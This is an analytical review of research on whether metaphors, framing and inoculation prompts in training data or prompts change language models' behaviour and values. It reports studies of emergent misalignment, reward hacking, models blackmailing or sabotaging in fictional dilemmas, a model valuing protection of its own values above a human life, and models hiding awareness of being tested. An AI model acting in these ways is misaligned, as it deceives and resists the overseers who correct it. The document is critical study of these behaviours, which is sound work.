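The automatic grading is a smaller worry. Hu and colleagues list it as a limitation because the grader may not share human intuitions, but they later checked it by labelling some responses themselves. In their published counts, which cover 100 responses from each condition, they put 66 random-mask responses and 37 metaphor-mask responses in the top two levels of harm, while the grader put 54 and 42 there. In this sample, the grader understated the difference between the conditions.

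### What did the masks remove?

The random masks matched the metaphor masks in number but not in type of word. A random token is often "the", "of" or a comma, which a reader can easily restore. Metaphorical words are mostly verbs, nouns and adjectives, which carry much more of the meaning. Masking "bypass" in advice to bypass a safety check removes the harmful instruction along with the metaphor. A model trained on the masked data may be less misaligned simply because the data contain less bad advice.

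The detector was also inaccurate. When Hu and colleagues tested it on a standard collection of annotated texts, it found 45% of the metaphors, and 49% of the words it flagged were metaphors. They argue, reasonably, that the missed metaphors make their experiment conservative, because they would shrink any difference between the two conditions. But they also say that false positives would introduce other differences by removing literal content. If the detector did no better on medical advice, about half of what it masked was literal.

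Few of the masked words would have been metaphor frames. The detector's instructions follow a method associated with Steen, which counts any word whose meaning in context contrasts with a more basic, concrete one. Its examples include "overwhelming", "feeling really down" and the "valuable" in "valuable work". Such words don't present an issue as something else, the way "Crime is a beast" does. So even if the masking result is right, it concerns everyday figurative vocabulary and would not show whether a model trained on reports that call crime a beast comes to favour prisons.

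The paper also lacks a separate result for the harmful data with nothing masked. It does show that misalignment on security questions rose with the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, from 2.3% after one epoch to 11.4% after five, 24.5% after ten and 47.1% after twenty. The last figure is identical to the random-mask result. Both figures may come from the same model, in which case the unmasked baseline is missing. If the 47.1% comes from a separate model trained on unmasked data, random masking made no difference.

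One version of the paper reports that the masking runs used the same settings as the poetry runs, which lasted ten epochs. If so, the appropriate baseline is the 24.5% for ten epochs. Compared with that, random masking nearly doubled misalignment, and masking metaphors didn't reduce it.

The epoch figures also show that misalignment depends strongly on how much a model has learned from the harmful data. If the masking runs lasted twenty epochs, the 28.8% after metaphor masking is about what twelve epochs of ordinary training would produce. Anything that made the data harder to learn from could have that effect.

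A better experiment would replace each metaphor with a literal phrase that preserves the advice, such as "avoid" for "bypass". The control would reword an equal number of literal phrases to provide a baseline, as paraphrases do in studies of prompts.

Such a baseline matters because other superficial changes to harmful data have large effects. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) converted requests for advice in the training data into requests for code, and insecure code into advice. For example, a question about what music the assistant likes became a request for a program that returns its favourite music, while the answer, "out-of-tune recorder solos", stayed the same. Changing the format in either direction reduced emergent misalignment in every model and dataset they tested, by an average of 52.5%. For comparison, masking metaphors instead of random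 tokens reduced Qwen3-32B's misalignment rate by 39% on security questions and 31% on legal ones.

The conversions weren't perfectly faithful. In one case, the advice version of insecure code adds a claim that fixing the flaw would be "unnecessary fussiness". Still, the conversions make it hard to attribute an effect of this size to metaphor unless other rewordings have a smaller effect.

Li and colleagues also offer an explanation that could apply to the masking experiment. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful responses to prompts that had been closer to that data (the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73). Masking content words may simply have moved the medical data further from the security questions. Anyone with the two masked datasets could check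 this before training a model.

Small changes to the test questions also affected the results. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, the harm scores of fine-tuned models had an average spread of 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Studies of fine-tuned models, like studies of prompt framing, therefore need to test more than one wording per question.

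### Metaphors in corrective examples

Hu and colleagues also tested whether metaphors help repair a misaligned model. They fine-tuned one on 10, 50 or 100 examples of good medical advice, with either the metaphors or random tokens masked. With 10 examples, 25% of answers were still in the most harmful category after metaphor masking, compared with 17% after random masking. With 50 examples the figures were 16% and 14%, and with 100 they were 10% and 9%.

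They conclude that metaphors help both good and bad behaviour spread. But the results also fit the simpler explanation that masking content words weakens whatever the model learns from the data, since masking harmful advice produces a less harmful model and masking good advice repairs a model less thoroughly.

In a final test, Hu and colleagues put examples of good advice in the prompt without changing the model's weights. They then changed one sentence in each of two examples. In the first, they replaced the journey and sprint in "fitness is a journey, not a two-week sprint" with a voyage across the Pacific and a harbour cruise, which they regard as a metaphor of danger. The share of most harmful answers rose from 20% to 40%. In the second, they made a metaphor more concrete by changing the body's "warning system" to its "dashboard check engine light", and the share fell from 40% to 20%.

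Hu and colleagues don't give the number of questions behind these percentages, which could be as few as five. With ten questions per version, a change from 20% to 40% would be only two more harmful answers, which would mean very little. That change would need about 40 questions per version to be statistically significant. The two unaltered examples also differed from each other by 20 points, as much as either metaphor appeared to change the result. Nobody tested what the sentences suggest to readers, so the researchers were assuming that a Pacific voyage suggests danger and a "sprint" does not.

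### The same code for a different purpose

A clearer way to study framing is to keep the assistant's responses the same and change the user's request. Betley and colleagues did this in their original study. In one dataset, users asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. In another, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Only the first dataset produced broad misalignment.

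Because the responses were identical, the difference can't have come from missing words or weaker examples. But the second dataset also changes the facts, since a teacher who asks for flawed code isn't deceived the way an unwarned customer is. Betley and colleagues suggested that the assistant's behaviour in the educational version can be explained without bad intentions. If they are right, the effect depends on what the request tells the model about the response, and a metaphor that added no such information might do nothing.

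The educational framing was less protective than it first appeared. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset. As in the original study, the copies gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The researchers then made the questions resemble the training data by adding that the user was preparing class materials and that the request was "for legitimate purposes only", and the misalignment rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both tests, so the added words alone don't explain the rise. The rate for GPT-4o, an older model, was only 0.3%.

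### Inoculation prompting

In educational data, each request is worded differently, so researchers can't easily tell which part of the wording matters. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added the same instruction, which described or asked for the unwanted behaviour, to every training example and removed it when they tested the model.

They first tried this on harmless habits, training GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and in all capital letters. Normally the model would learn both. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model usually learned only the capitals and answered new questions in English.

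The researchers then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example of insecure code. Models trained this way still learned to write insecure code but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. The same sentence had the same effect with data on reward hacking and on unpopular artistic tastes, even though tastes such as a fondness for bad recorder music aren't evil.

The study includes a placebo control, which the masking experiment lacks. One prompt that prevented misalignment described the model as writing code that often has a subtle error. A nearly identical placebo prompt replaced the mention of the error with a remark that users often ask for code. Neither the placebo nor a meaningless string prevented misalignment, which rules out the possibility that any extra text would have worked.

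Telling a model that it is evil tends to make it behave worse in that conversation, but putting the same words in the training data leads to better behaviour later, when they are absent. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because the instruction makes the bad response less surprising. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the training responses more probable, so if the instruction has already made a response probable, fine-tuning changes the model's general behaviour less.

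Two further results support this. Tan and colleagues taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" suppressed the Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, but "You are Alice" suppressed the capitals less well than an explicit instruction, so the mechanism is not fully reliable. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the instructions that made a model misbehave most before training protected it best when used during training.

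Single words also mattered in the insecure-code experiment. Prompts that mentioned malice almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while prompts that mentioned only being evil reduced it somewhat less. This is probably the closest research on training data has come to the beast and virus experiment, though neither "malice" nor "evil" is a metaphor here.

### Behaviour that comes back

Inoculation often hides a behaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The copies behaved well without a system prompt, but harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

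A prompt can bring a behaviour back even when it means something different from the training instruction. In another of their experiments, the training data contained 90 answers that fitted the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses that used a particular format. Training with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying reduced this to almost nothing in most runs. When the same prompt was present during testing, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial with the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, though it varied greatly between runs.

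*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports much the same result for inoculation done before a model's later training. The researchers used an invented word for a kind of quarantined environment. When a test prompt mentioned quarantine, the misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51. Prompts that negated the original instruction often still raised the score.

Whether a prompt brings back a suppressed behaviour may depend on how closely the internal states it produces in the model resemble those produced by the training examples. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared these states in fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Prompts that brought back a suppressed behaviour produced states more like those of the inoculated training examples, and this similarity predicted the prompts' effect better than similarity in wording or meaning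 did. The evidence covers two behaviours and is correlational, so it doesn't show that the internal similarity causes the behaviour to return.

Training closer to commercial practice seems to reduce misalignment but not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write its own wrong answers to trivia questions and then fine-tuned it on them. With the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. With similar or opposite prompts, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment.

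### Permission in prompts and in documents

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during this training became broadly misaligned. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated but mostly did not become misaligned in other ways.

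Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B and asked whether the permission has to be in the prompt. They gave the model 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. One group of models had a prompt that described reward hacking as aligned behaviour. Another had no such prompt but had first been trained on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses.

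The documents led the models to describe reward hacking favourably, defend it under challenge and approve of their own cheating. After reinforcement learning, however, these models were more misaligned than models trained without them, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores in the group of four, which gives p = 0.008. The models with permission in the prompt were about as well behaved as models that never learned to cheat.

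This comparison counts each training run as one observation, so it accounts for variation between runs. Some of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because in one test the documents alone made models more willing to sabotage a monitoring system. The conclusion held without that test (p = 0.016).

Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can undo an old one. In a second experiment, documents described reward hackers as consequentialists. Models trained on these documents that then learned to cheat did give more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in topic and number of documents. Both used a single model, and 200 million tokens is little text compared with a model's original training data.

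Inoculation may not work in every model. Jose and Stastny note that a team at the UK AI Security Institute also reproduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking but found no measurable benefit from inoculation in its models.

### Rewording descriptions of values

All of these experiments start with bad behaviour. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on questionnaires about values. They wrote 594 descriptions of ten basic values, such as security and conformity, and asked three small open-weight models to rate each one from 1 to 6. To weaken a value, they fine-tuned the model to rate that value's descriptions 1 and keep its usual ratings for the rest. They trained a control model the same way but left all the ratings unchanged.

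They then gave the models personal quarrels from the Reddit forum used in the study of changed narration. For each quarrel, they had predicted which verdict someone who cared less about the value would reach, and they measured how far the model's probabilities moved towards it. Weakening most values moved verdicts in the expected direction. Weakening conformity lowered its ratings in the questionnaire but did not have the expected effect on verdicts in any of the three models.

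Nie and colleagues noticed that the conformity descriptions were mostly about restraint, with words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules". They had GPT-4o rewrite those descriptions in terms of action, and rewrite the descriptions of three other values in terms of restraint. The table shows movement towards the expected verdict, in percentage points, before and after rewriting for three of the four values. Negative numbers mean movement away from that verdict.

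| Value | Rewritten as | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Action | −3.6 → 3.6 | −2.4 → 2.8 | −3.0 → 2.0 |
| Benevolence | Restraint | 3.5 → −0.6 | 9.0 → 1.3 | 14.0 → 10.4 |
| Universalism | Restraint | 3.6 → −0.2 | 8.2 → 2.2 | 14.6 → −11.8 |

Every change was in the predicted direction, including those for self-direction, the fourth value. Testing the prediction both ways is a strength, because rewriting that only damaged the descriptions should not have improved the results for conformity.

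But Nie and colleagues chose conformity because it had failed and the other values because they had worked. If results vary by chance between training runs, repeating the training would tend to raise the worst result and lower the best ones even without any rewriting. The p-values don't rule this out, because they compare posts, not training runs. Retraining on ordinary paraphrases that keep the original emphasis on action or restraint would be a useful control.

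The rewriting may also have changed the values described. One self-direction statement was originally "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel in my studies." The new version says that clear personal goals are important for staying motivated. It no longer mentions setting the goals oneself, which is close to what self-direction means. A model trained to reject the new version learns to reject something slightly different, so the weaker effect on its verdicts may come from the change in meaning.

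## When does a changed answer show a changed value?

Suppose a model recommends street patrols for Addison in 60% of runs after the beast report and 45% after the virus report, a larger gap than ordinary paraphrases ever produce. The shift is real, but its cause may have nothing to do with the model's values. For example, the metaphor may have given the model information or hinted at what the user wanted to hear. An experimenter can test for each cause.

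### Other causes of a real shift

If frames inform people, as Flusberg and colleagues hold, they may also inform models. Suppose a model recommends patrols when it estimates that most crimes in a city are violent, and schools otherwise. If it puts the violent share in Addison at 60% after "beast" and 40% after "virus", it will recommend different policies although its priorities are the same. Researchers can test for this by asking for the estimate under each metaphor, then repeating the experiment with the true share stated in both reports. If the recommendations no longer differ, the metaphor worked through the model's beliefs. That would fit the human studies, where metaphors affected beliefs but had no detectable effect on intentions.

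Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, turn this distinction into a general method. They ask a model for its beliefs, estimate its preferences from its choices, and work out how much of its poor performance comes from factual errors and how much from misaligned preferences. The method describes a model's behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it.

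A metaphor can also suggest what the user wants. Someone who calls crime a beast probably wants tougher policing, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models adjust their political answers to a description of the user's politics. An experimenter could test whether this explains a changed answer by stating in some prompts that the user hopes to hire more police and in others that the user hopes to fund schools. If the metaphor changes answers only when the prompt leaves out the user's wishes, the model was probably using it to guess them. The stated wish mustn't be so strong that every answer follows it, because then no metaphor could make a difference.

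Some cues are close to instructions. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than for use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one raised premium choices by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised them by 36%. A shopper who mentions a special treat has nearly said which product they want, so picking the premium one may simply be helpful.

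Models may try to please users even when nobody asks for an opinion. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose which of two questions to answer. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome to the asker. The average penalty was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

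Alternatively, the metaphor may have led the model to play a role. A report about a beast ravaging a city reads like the start of a thriller, and the model may answer like a character in one. An experimenter can check this by giving the model the same role in both versions, such as the city's budget analyst. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *Teaching Claude Why*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although a different name is no reason to care less about cancer research. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs usually behave in such stories.

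The answer format can also create a preference. If a model must choose between police and schools, changing the metaphor might move it from choosing police 45% of the time to 55%. But if the model answers "it depends" 95% of the time under both metaphors when that option is allowed, most of the original shift was in answers it gave only because it had to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Between 48% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. Neutral answers show that a forced choice can make a preference look firmer than it is. They don't prove that a model lacks values, since a person who cares about both truthfulness and privacy might also say that it depends.

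Finally, the score may change even though the recommendation does not. Suppose a model reads the beast report and proposes to "hunt down the causes of crime" by funding schools. A grading model that scores answers for toughness may rate this answer as tough because of the word "hunt", even though the policy is to fund schools. Researchers can check for this by rewriting a set of answers in beast, virus and plain vocabulary, keeping the policies identical, and seeing whether the grader gives each version of an answer the same score. Graders can also go wrong in less obvious ways. When Kutasov and colleagues used an existing scoring model to select examples of good behaviour for training, the results were worse than when they selected examples by what the AI had done. They think the scoring model was poor at recognising good behaviour in those situations.

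### Persistence, action and transfer

Most of these explanations require the metaphor to be in the prompt. If a fine-tuned model still favours patrols in a new conversation about a plainly worded report, the prompt contains no metaphor that could inform it, hint at the user's wishes or suggest a role. This is why persistence is a mark of a value. But a plain prompt is also a context that can affect the answer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare question with the same question inside a writing task, such as a news article or a Reddit post. The bare question produced formal, essay-like reasoning, and its results often differed more from those of the writing tasks than the writing tasks' results differed from one another. An experimenter should therefore test persistence in several plain settings.

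A second sign of a changed value is agreement between what a model says and what it does. A model may call prevention the best response to crime, then give most of the money to patrols when it drafts Addison's budget. The metaphor may have changed how the model talks about crime without changing how it acts. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) call the principles that models endorse in the abstract their stated preferences, and their choices in concrete scenarios their revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues object that a concrete scenario can still be hypothetical, as when a prompt tells a model that it controls a runaway trolley. Their own experiments required models to carry out the tasks they chose, such as converting 160 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, although nobody knows whether such work is a burden to a model.

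The measured agreement between a model's stated values and its choices depends heavily on the answer format. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of 16 values, based on abstract questions, with its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both the questions and the dilemmas forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer the abstract questions neutrally, because only its clearer preferences then counted. When models could also answer the dilemmas neutrally, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many of them, since few decisive answers remained. A low correlation may mean that a model acts against its stated values, or only that it has no firm view on most of the questions.

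*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) made a stricter comparison. It estimated preferences from models' answers outside a game, then used them to predict outcomes in the game's final round, where no later move could affect the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself earned. Errors about the partner's earnings and the environment varied with the game and the model. Similarly, a model's answers about how a city should spend its money could be a poor guide to how the model would spend it.

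The third mark, transfer to unlike situations, is needed because the same answers can come from different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how a model should behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. In the crime case, two models might learn from the same examples to recommend prison for Addison's burglars, one because prison prevents further burglaries and the other because burglars deserve it. They would give identical answers about Addison but differ on a burglar who is too old and ill to offend again.

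### Training on examples and on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested transfer in a developer's own alignment training. They further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data. Their main test measured how often the model took the harmful option in fictional dilemmas where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
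|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The AI always behaved well in the first two kinds of training data, so the drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence that the reasons mattered. But a low score on this test was weak evidence of how a model would behave elsewhere. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained to give advice did better in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in situations far from its training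 much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. No version of Opus was trained on such dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than examples alone. The evidence supports this for their main test, but reasons may not explain all of the difference in the audits. The largest set of test-like dilemmas also included ethical reasoning, yet the model trained on it did worse in the audits than the one trained on advice. The advice data also differed in that the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma, and Claude had rewritten every response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

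Training on documents also helped. Texts about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. But models, even Claude Opus 4.5, still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, so a model can learn to describe a character's values without fully adopting them.

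OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found much less persistence and transfer. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs act well, a second copy on the same number in which AIs act badly, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on the documents scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model used tools, all three had about the same average score.

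OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped in conversations by making alignment a more prominent topic, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly. Only comparing the good and bad examples could reveal this. With only one run of each kind, small differences between the copies could be due to chance, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a lasting change in values. The documents also gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative, so including reasons doesn't guarantee transfer. The companies' results may differ because Anthropic's later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and OpenAI's did not.

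Transfer is still not routine, despite the success of *Teaching Claude Why*. Seven months after Anthropic published those results, Jack Lindsey, who leads work there on understanding models' internals, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement without a failure rate, but if deliberate character training often has only narrow effects, a researcher who finds that metaphors in training data changed some answers should not assume that the effect is broad.

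### Do models have values to change?

Some researchers doubt that models have stable values. On this view, a model learns many ways of responding from many kinds of text, and the context determines which one it uses. A metaphor would then change which one the model uses, and there would be no underlying value for it to change.

Trhlik and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They had five models compare 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy, either in answer to a bare question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' choices differed significantly between two contexts in 37% of comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, they also tested ordinary rewording, which made a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests, compared with 22 of 60 for changes of context.

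In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving lives, receiving money and preventing an AI's shutdown. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

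Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure compares only the two most extreme contexts, and the average difference between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55. The rates are also ratios of scores, with "no change" set to zero, so they become unstable when an outcome scores near zero. If one outcome scores 2 and another moves from 0.1 to 0.2, the exchange rate halves from 20 to 10 although the scores have barely changed.

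Trhlik and colleagues say they did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what users expect, so it is unclear from the study why context mattered. A model that ranks countries differently in a Reddit post may only be writing what Reddit users would write, while its own preferences stay the same.

The opposing evidence is that models' choices are largely consistent with one another. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied 23 models and found that a single scale of value could summarise each model's choices between pairs of outcomes. The scale fitted more capable models better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports similar results for seven newer models. Rankings fitted to some of a model's choices predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

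Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were also less likely to choose in circles, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Across the 20 models, the correlation between capability and the rate of such cycles was −0.67 for choices between questions. Part of the trend may come from weaker models that tend to pick whichever option is in a certain position. When they excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for occupational tasks, and the latter was not statistically significant. Some preferences were hard to explain as products of training. For example, models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, than of a creative one, such as writing metaphors.

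The two bodies of evidence are compatible because one tests coherence and the other tests stability. Coherence means that a model's choices in one setting fit a single ranking, and stability means that the ranking stays the same in other settings. A model's ranking of responses to crime could be coherent but unstable. For example, the model might consistently rank patrols above prisons, prisons above schools and schools above welfare after the beast report, then consistently reverse that order after the virus report.

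A coherent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work from models by offering outcomes that the models ranked highly, but found no reliable effect. Wang and colleagues also report that Yamin's team found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

The evidence so far favours a middle position, that models have fairly stable broad priorities and much less stable views on close calls. Addison's choice between patrols and education is a close call, at least for people. A metaphor could change a model's answer there without changing its values.

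### Evidence from inside the model

Some researchers look for values in a model's internal activity. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature based on the texts that activate it. These texts might be about predators, for example, or about refusing a request. Researchers can then suppress the feature and see whether the model's answers change.

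Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used features from a related tool to study the effect of a single sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option factual questions correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48%. Suppressing one feature associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%. Guessing would give only about 50%, so the model must still have had the information needed for most of the correct answers. Goel and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, but it shows how evidence from inside a model can distinguish between explanations that predict the same answers.

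The same method could test the crime metaphors. Suppose that "beast" activated a feature for violence, and suppressing that feature removed the difference between the beast and virus answers. This would show how the metaphor produced the shift. A difference in activity alone, like the one Hu and colleagues reported, can't show that. But the feature might represent a belief that Addison's crime is violent, a guess that the user fears violence, or the tone of a thriller. Its label would fit all three, so distinguishing them would require further tests of the model's behaviour.

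Internal differences can also persist with little effect on a model's answers. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject often leaves a trace in the model's internal activity that is detectable even when it processes unrelated text. A model trained on reports that describe crime as a beast might still show that trace in a conversation about tax fraud, yet recommend the same punishment as before.

Internal evidence may be most useful for detecting when a model recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained networks to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, these descriptions showed that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested during an audit before its release, although it had not said so. Written reasoning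 may reveal less of this awareness in future, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where adding or subtracting a pattern of activity worked better than more complex methods. An experimenter could use either approach to reduce a model's awareness of being tested and then present the Addison report again. If the gap between "beast" and "virus" disappeared, the model had probably been responding to the experiment rather than the metaphor. If the gap remained, the experimenter would still need to test whether it persisted in plain wording and carried over to other kinds of decision.

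## What should a study show before its claim is accepted?

A study can claim that wording changed a model's answer, gave it a lasting disposition, or changed its values. Good evidence for one of these claims may be no evidence for the next. The table gives the evidence each claim needs, depending on whether the researcher varied the prompt or the training data. Each row's requirements add to those in the rows above.

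| Claim | Frame in the prompt | Frame in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shift | Across many texts, answers differ from those to a literal control, in a predicted direction and by more than paraphrases differ | The same, across several training runs, with a control version of the data reworded to the same extent |
| Lasting disposition | The difference remains in a new conversation in plain wording, which is possible only if the system keeps notes | The difference appears in new conversations in plain wording, in several settings |
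| Value change | A prompt study can't show this, because the model's weights stay the same | The difference also appears in other question formats, in what the model does and in unlike situations, and rival explanations fail their tests |

The crime experiments and the model studies that followed them supply a reason for each requirement:

- Include a literal control, because the 2011 experiments compared only "beast" with "virus" and couldn't show which word had moved readers.
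- Fix the norms before coding any answers, because reclassifying neighbourhood watches afterwards turned a gap of −6.8 points into one of +4.5.
- Use many texts, because nearly all the crime experiments used one report about one city.
- Predict a direction and test frames that favour each answer, because every frame in Hwang and colleagues' study favoured the option the model had rejected, so any instability looked like success.
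- Test the interaction before claiming that a condition matters, because Gaele and colleagues concluded that war metaphors alarm Republicans from a rise in fear that did not differ reliably between the parties.
- Name the smallest effect worth caring about, because the first three Amsterdam experiments had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a small one.
- Report null results, because metaphor experiments in journals found an average effect of 0.13 and those published elsewhere found 0.05.

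### Many texts as well as many samples

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model recommends police more often when a report calls crime a beast than when it calls crime a problem. The metaphor won't have the same effect in every report. It might add 15 points in a report about burglary and nothing in one about fraud. The standard error of the average effect is:

SE = √( τ²/m + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(mn) )

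Here m is the number of texts, n is the number of samples for each version of each text, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across texts. p₁ and p₂ are the shares recommending police under the two wordings. If both are near one half, the bracketed term is about 0.5. The table compares two designs when τ is 0.10, or ten percentage points.

| Design | τ²/m | Sampling term | Standard error | A shift of 8 points |
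|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 text, 1,000 samples per version | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 10.2 points | 0.8 standard errors |
| 50 texts, 20 samples per version of each | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 2.6 points | 3.0 standard errors |

Both designs use 1,000 answers for each wording, but an eight-point shift is within the noise in the first design and statistically significant in the second (p ≈ 0.003).

A researcher with the first design could easily miss the problem, because treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which makes the shift look certain. That standard error is correct for the one report but wrong for crime reports in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for test scores, between accuracy on a test's own questions and accuracy on similar questions outside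 it. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, according to *New Report*, a summary of that work by the US standards agency NIST.

The researcher doesn't need to know τ in advance. With 50 texts, the researcher can calculate the gap for each text, then divide the standard deviation of the 50 gaps by √50 to get the standard error of the average gap. With one text there is only one gap, so the researcher can't estimate how much the effect varies between texts.

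Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate such errors for language models. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, follows Miller in averaging the answers to each question before calculating an error. *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for these calculations, cites Miller's finding that the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one, which ignores the grouping.

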